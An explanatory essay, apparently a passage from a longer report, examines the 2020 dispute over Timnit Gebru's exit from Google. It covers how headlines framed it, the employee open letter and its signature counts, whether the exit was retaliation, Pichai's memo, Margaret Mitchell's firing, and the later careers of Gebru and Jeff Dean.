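It is also unclear which parts of the list email Google objected to, because Kacholia referred only to "certain aspects" of it. Google may have objected to what Gebru wrote about diversity work, which Dean complained about, or to her telling the list about the confidential feedback. Google later told Simonite that managers had been guarded with her partly because they feared she would spread their comments within the company. But neither Kacholia nor Dean gave this as a reason for ending her employment early.

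Neither side changed its position afterward. In early 2021 Dean announced the end of an internal review and said he was sorry Google had not handled the situation "with more sensitivity", but in June Google still maintained that Gebru had resigned. In a March 2022 interview with the Associated Press, which Fortune (2022) ran, she said Google had fired her. Her former team had by then coined the verb "resignated", which Steve Inskeep explained in NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020) as having someone announce your resignation when you haven't resigned.

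### How the headlines described it

Headline writers had to choose a word for the exit before most of this was known. Reuters was the most cautious. The Jakarta Post ran its report, by Dave and Dastin (2020), as "Top AI ethics researcher says Google fired her; company denies it". This headline commits Reuters only to saying that Gebru made a claim and Google denied it, which is easy to check and true whoever was right, but it doesn't help readers decide between the two accounts. The article was more informative. Oman Observer's version, *Top AI researcher says Google fired her; company denies it* (2020), reported that Dean told staff Gebru "had threatened to resign", which is closer to her account than to his.

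The Independent published a report by the same two reporters that day under the headline *AI ethics researcher says Google fired her after she criticised diversity efforts*. This headline leaves out the denial and adds a probable motive. Strictly, "after" gives only the order of events, but most people will read it as "because". As Dave and Dastin's case shows, a headline may reveal little about the reporters named under it.

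The New York Times also attributed the claim of a firing to Gebru, so its headline asserts only that she said Google fired her. The reason the headline gives is harder to defend. It reports her as saying Google fired her "over" the research paper, but in her tweet she blamed the email to the mailing list, as the article's second paragraph makes clear. The Times could correctly reply that the email was partly about the paper.

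Fortune avoided choosing between the two accounts by using the word "departure" in Kahn (2020), *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*. That word is accurate on either account. Misbar's headline is more likely to mislead people who read nothing else, because it states Google's version as fact, although the article rejects it.

The Guardian's headline on Wong's article is mainly a claim about the protest, which a reader could check against the open letter. Unless "firing" is the workers' own term, the headline also commits the Guardian to Gebru's side of the dispute over who ended her job. The word "exit" would have avoided this. The headline does not commit the paper to any view of Google's motives.

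CJR went furthest, with a headline stating that Google "silences and then fires" a Black expert, alleging two separate acts. The article itself was more careful, reporting that Gebru "says she was effectively fired". The piece appeared on 10 December, a week after Kacholia's reply became public, and that reply makes "fires" defensible. "Silences" is harder to defend as a plain statement of fact, because it assumes Google blocked the paper to suppress its content, and Google maintained that the paper was not good enough.

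## The protest by employees and researchers

The open letter supporting Gebru was posted on the blogging site Medium late on Thursday 3 December 2020 (TechTarget, 2020), a day after she announced that Google had fired her. It came from Google Walkout for Real Change, an account set up by the organizers of the 2018 walkout. Employees signed through a link on Google's internal network, and everyone else signed by email, according to alphabetworkers.

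NPR quoted the letter as saying that Gebru had faced "defensiveness, racism, gaslighting, research censorship, and now a retaliatory firing". The signers wanted Dean and the other managers who had rejected the paper to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had decided. They also wanted a public explanation. Kahn quoted their call for "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom", but mentioned no demand that Google give Gebru her job back. Google declined to comment.

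In the version that Data Center Dynamics quoted, the letter appears to misstate the share of Black employees at Google as 1.6%. Kahn, citing Google's diversity report, put the share at 3.4% of US staff and gave 1.6% as the figure for Black women alone. The organizers probably confused the two numbers, but both are low enough that the mistake hardly affects their argument.

### The signatures

On Thursday evening NPR counted more than 200 employees and a similar number of outsiders among the signers. By midmorning in California on Friday 4 December, Kahn had counted nearly 600 employees among more than 1,400 signers, and Dice (2020) gave the number of employees that day as 591. The headline on Wong's article, also dated 4 December, gives the number of employees as more than 1,200. These figures may not conflict, because the number of employees had almost tripled overnight and could have doubled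 again by Friday night, or an editor could have updated the headline later.

More than four-fifths of the Google employees who signed did so in roughly the first week, while outsiders kept signing in larger numbers after that. People of Color in Tech (2020) reported 2,278 signatures from employees and 3,114 from others around 10 December, and the final totals were about 2,700 and 4,300.

The employee count measures how many people at Google cared enough to sign knowing that their employer might see their names, which makes it more meaningful than a count of retweets. Mark Díaz, one of the researchers whose names Google had wanted removed from the paper, signed early. But the count can't show which of the letter's charges people agreed with. Someone who thought Google had treated Gebru rudely, but had no view on whether it had censored her, could only sign the whole letter or not sign at all.

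The petition also reveals very little about the employees who didn't sign, who were the great majority of Google's workforce. Some presumably agreed with Dean, others had never heard of Gebru, and others sympathized but were afraid. One employee who criticized the company to NPR over the affair asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. The 2018 walkout drew about seven times as many employees as signed for Gebru, but it was about sexual harassment, which directly affected far more of them, and it's easier to be anonymous in a crowd than on a petition. An anonymous survey of Google's research staff would have been much better evidence of what her colleagues thought.

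### Outside researchers and Google's defenders

Several researchers outside Google spoke mainly about the company's reputation. Joy Buolamwini said that the ouster "severely undermines Google's credibility for supporting rigorous research on AI ethics", though as Gebru's co-author on *Gender Shades* she was hardly neutral. BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* quoted Ali Alkhatib, a research fellow at the University of San Francisco, who found it shocking that Google would "sabotage its efforts to become a credible center of research".

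Dan Jurafsky, a Stanford scholar of language and computing, signed the open letter. *In solidarity with Dr. Timnit Gebru* (2020), a statement in The Stanford Daily, named him among the signers. It also simplified the story in Gebru's favor by saying she had refused to retract the paper or remove her name. She had offered to remove her name on certain conditions.

The press quoted far more of Gebru's supporters than of Google's. Dean gave the fullest public defense of the company. He complained that the paper was late and had gaps in its research and, according to The National's summary of his email, that Gebru's demands were unrealistic. Employees who agreed with him had little reason to say so publicly, given the scorn he was getting. They could have made a reasonable case, since many companies would want to part with a manager who sent two such emails in one day, however good her research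 was. The complaint about her demands is less convincing, because one of her conditions was a more transparent review process, and Google promised changes to that process within three months.

### Was it retaliation?

Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a complaint or organizing colleagues. Showing that the employer acted for that reason is usually the hard part, since employers rarely admit it. When Google dismissed the four engineers in 2019, for instance, it cited data security.

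Gebru had complained about how Google treated women and people of color and about how managers had handled her paper. A day later, Google acted to her disadvantage. Even if she had resigned, she lost the time she had meant to stay and the chance to change her mind. The evidence of motive is unusually direct, because Kacholia cited Gebru's email to the mailing list as the reason for ending her job at once.

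Google's best answer is that it objected to how Gebru complained, not to the complaint itself. An employer can discipline a manager for telling people to abandon their work, even in an email that also raises a grievance. But the complaint and how she made it are hard to separate here, because Gebru's advice to stop writing diversity documents was part of her complaint that leaders ignored them. It would help to know how Google had treated managers who sent equally harsh emails about other subjects.

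However, the mailing list doesn't explain why Gebru was leaving. According to Kacholia, she was going anyway because Google had refused her conditions. The evidence of retaliation is therefore fairly strong for the immediate cutoff but much weaker for the exit as a whole. The open letter's phrase "retaliatory firing" doesn't distinguish between the two.

Gebru's own remarks suggest different explanations for her exit. "If a lot of the leaders want you out, they'll find a way," she said in The Next Web (2020), which suggests that managers had wanted her gone and used her ultimatum as an excuse. But she also told NPR, "I don't feel like they thought it through." People can retaliate in haste, but a hasty decision doesn't fit well with a plan to get rid of her.

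Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of Gebru's, told NPR that Google had fired Gebru "because of who she is and not because of what she did", which would be discrimination rather than retaliation. Ozoma had worked at Google and then left Pinterest after raising concerns about its treatment of Black employees. She believed Google would have kept a white man who behaved in the same way, but NPR's story gives no example of one.

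Ozoma also said that Google was "doing this over and over again". The cases Wong had covered in 2019 and the labor board's complaint about two fired activists give this some support. NPR reported that complaint as a finding that Google had broken the law, but it was only an accusation. A history of retaliation would make it more likely that Google retaliated again, but it can't establish why Kacholia acted as she did.

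### Pichai's memo

Sundar Pichai wrote to all employees on Wednesday 9 December. He said he was sorry that the reaction to Gebru's departure had "seeded doubts" and led some people to question their place at Google. He promised that Google would review whether it could have followed a "more respectful process", according to NPR's *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* (2020).

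Gebru replied to the memo on Twitter the same day. She read it as an apology for "how it played out", not for what Google had done to her, and objected to its mention of "de-escalation strategies", which she thought portrayed her as an "angry Black woman". She complained in Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) that it contained "no plans for accountability". Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, wrote that it presented the firing as "something akin to a weather event". Ozoma told Axios that it was almost word for word what Pinterest had put out after she left. She also criticized journalists, including those at Axios, for treating the memo as an olive branch.

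Gebru's reading of the apology is correct. Pichai apologized for the doubts her exit had caused, not for the exit. In his defense, he had just announced a review, and admitting fault then would have made it rather pointless. But the review he described was about whether Google had been respectful enough. He could have asked whether the managers had been right to block the paper and end her job, but nothing in the passages NPR and Axios quoted suggests that he did.

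### The Ethical AI team's demands

Gebru's colleagues were especially angry that Google kept calling her exit a resignation. They had published a letter denying it, and on 8 December Mitchell tweeted that Gebru had copied her on the email that set the conditions. Mitchell said she hadn't realized this was the supposed resignation "because she didn't even mention resignation". She is one of the few people known to have received that email, so her account is useful evidence. However, Gebru told Bloomberg, which Fortune repeated, that she had said she would resign if Google did not address her concerns. She may have written only of "a last date" without using the word "resignation".

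On 16 December, a week after Pichai's memo, Alex Hanna sent him and other executives a letter on behalf of the Ethical AI team. It went much further than the open letter. The team wanted Google to offer Gebru her job back at a higher level and Dean and Kacholia to apologize to her. It also asked to have Kacholia removed from its chain of command, writing that "we have lost trust in her as a leader" (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). The letter called for racial literacy training for managers and a public commitment to academic integrity.

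The team also asked Google not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru. Its members wrote that the company tended to "harm and marginalize workers without outright firing them", according to NPR's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020). The walkout organizers Whittaker and Stapleton had described similar treatment in 2019.

The team's letter is in some ways better evidence than thousands of signatures, because the team had worked under these managers and knew how they behaved, though its members were also loyal to Gebru. Their hardest demand to meet was for the freedom to do research that went against Google's "short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas". A university can promise that fairly easily, but a company would be paying people to argue against its own products, and would be tempted to break its promise whenever they argued well.

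### The inquiry and its results

Google finished its inquiry on 19 February 2021 and did not publish the findings. Dean apologized to staff for how the company had handled Gebru's exit. At a staff meeting that day, he said he took "some amount of responsibility" for what had happened but did not apologize directly to Gebru, according to The National (2021). Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that Google would streamline its process for publishing research, hire more people to work on keeping staff, and adopt new procedures for sensitive exits. Google also planned to grade executives on their progress on diversity.

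KVIA carried Gebru's response that Google had fired her for an email asking for things and now said it should probably do some of them, "without holding anyone accountable for their actions". She had a point, since she had told the mailing list to focus on holding leaders accountable, and grading executives is a way of doing that. She had also asked for a better research review. The fact that Google decided to adopt similar ideas suggests that her complaints had substance, though it doesn't show that Google ended her job because of them.

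Google had done little of what the team's letter asked. It did not bring Gebru back, and it continued to say that she had resigned. It did move the team under Marian Croak, a senior Black executive, which probably removed Kacholia from the chain of command as the team had asked, but some members felt blindsided by the change. Without access to the inquiry's findings, nobody outside Google can judge whether these measures addressed them.

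### Mitchell's dismissal

Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, on the day Dean apologized. The company had locked her out of its systems five weeks earlier, after she used automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reported that Google's security software had detected her removing large amounts of data. Google said a review had confirmed multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and "private data of other employees".

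Mitchell wrote that firing Gebru had set off a "domino effect of trauma" for the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". VentureBeat reported that shortly before the investigation, she had told Google in an email that the firing was "a really, really, really terrible decision". When Google first locked her out, the newly formed Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, said it was concerned that Google was retaliating for her activism and her support of Gebru.

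The case that Google retaliated is weaker for Mitchell than for Gebru. Google gave a specific reason that had nothing to do with Mitchell's opinions, and she acknowledged running the search. Most companies would probably dismiss someone who took colleagues' private data, whatever the purpose. But she was looking for evidence of discrimination, and only Google knows exactly what she took and whether it has been more lenient with people who took as much for other reasons. Dismissing her on the day of the apology was at best clumsy, because it made the apology much harder to believe.

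Other people left voluntarily, including David Baker, an engineering director who had been at Google for 16 years, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, according to AI News (2021). Resigning is a much stronger protest than signing a letter, but CNN counted only two such resignations by late February. Samy Bengio announced in April that he was leaving. His farewell email did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, and Fortune (2021) noted that the February reorganization had reduced his responsibilities, so he may have had more than one reason to go.

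### Gebru and Dean since then

On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after she announced her firing, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute. It studies how AI affects marginalized groups, particularly in Africa and among African immigrants in the United States. Because it is independent, it can criticize Google's products without Google's permission.

On 30 September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, an international prize founded in 1980 for work toward a more just and peaceful world. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) credited her with "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The foundation chose that year's four recipients from 200 nominations, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026).

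Dean stayed at Google for more than five years after the dispute and became its chief scientist in 2023. On 5 August 2026, Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, a longtime colleague. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation that will use AI to speed up scientific research. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Google would be a founding investor. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean said Discovery Loop might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He was talking about scientific discovery and gave no sign that the events of 2020 had influenced his decision to leave.
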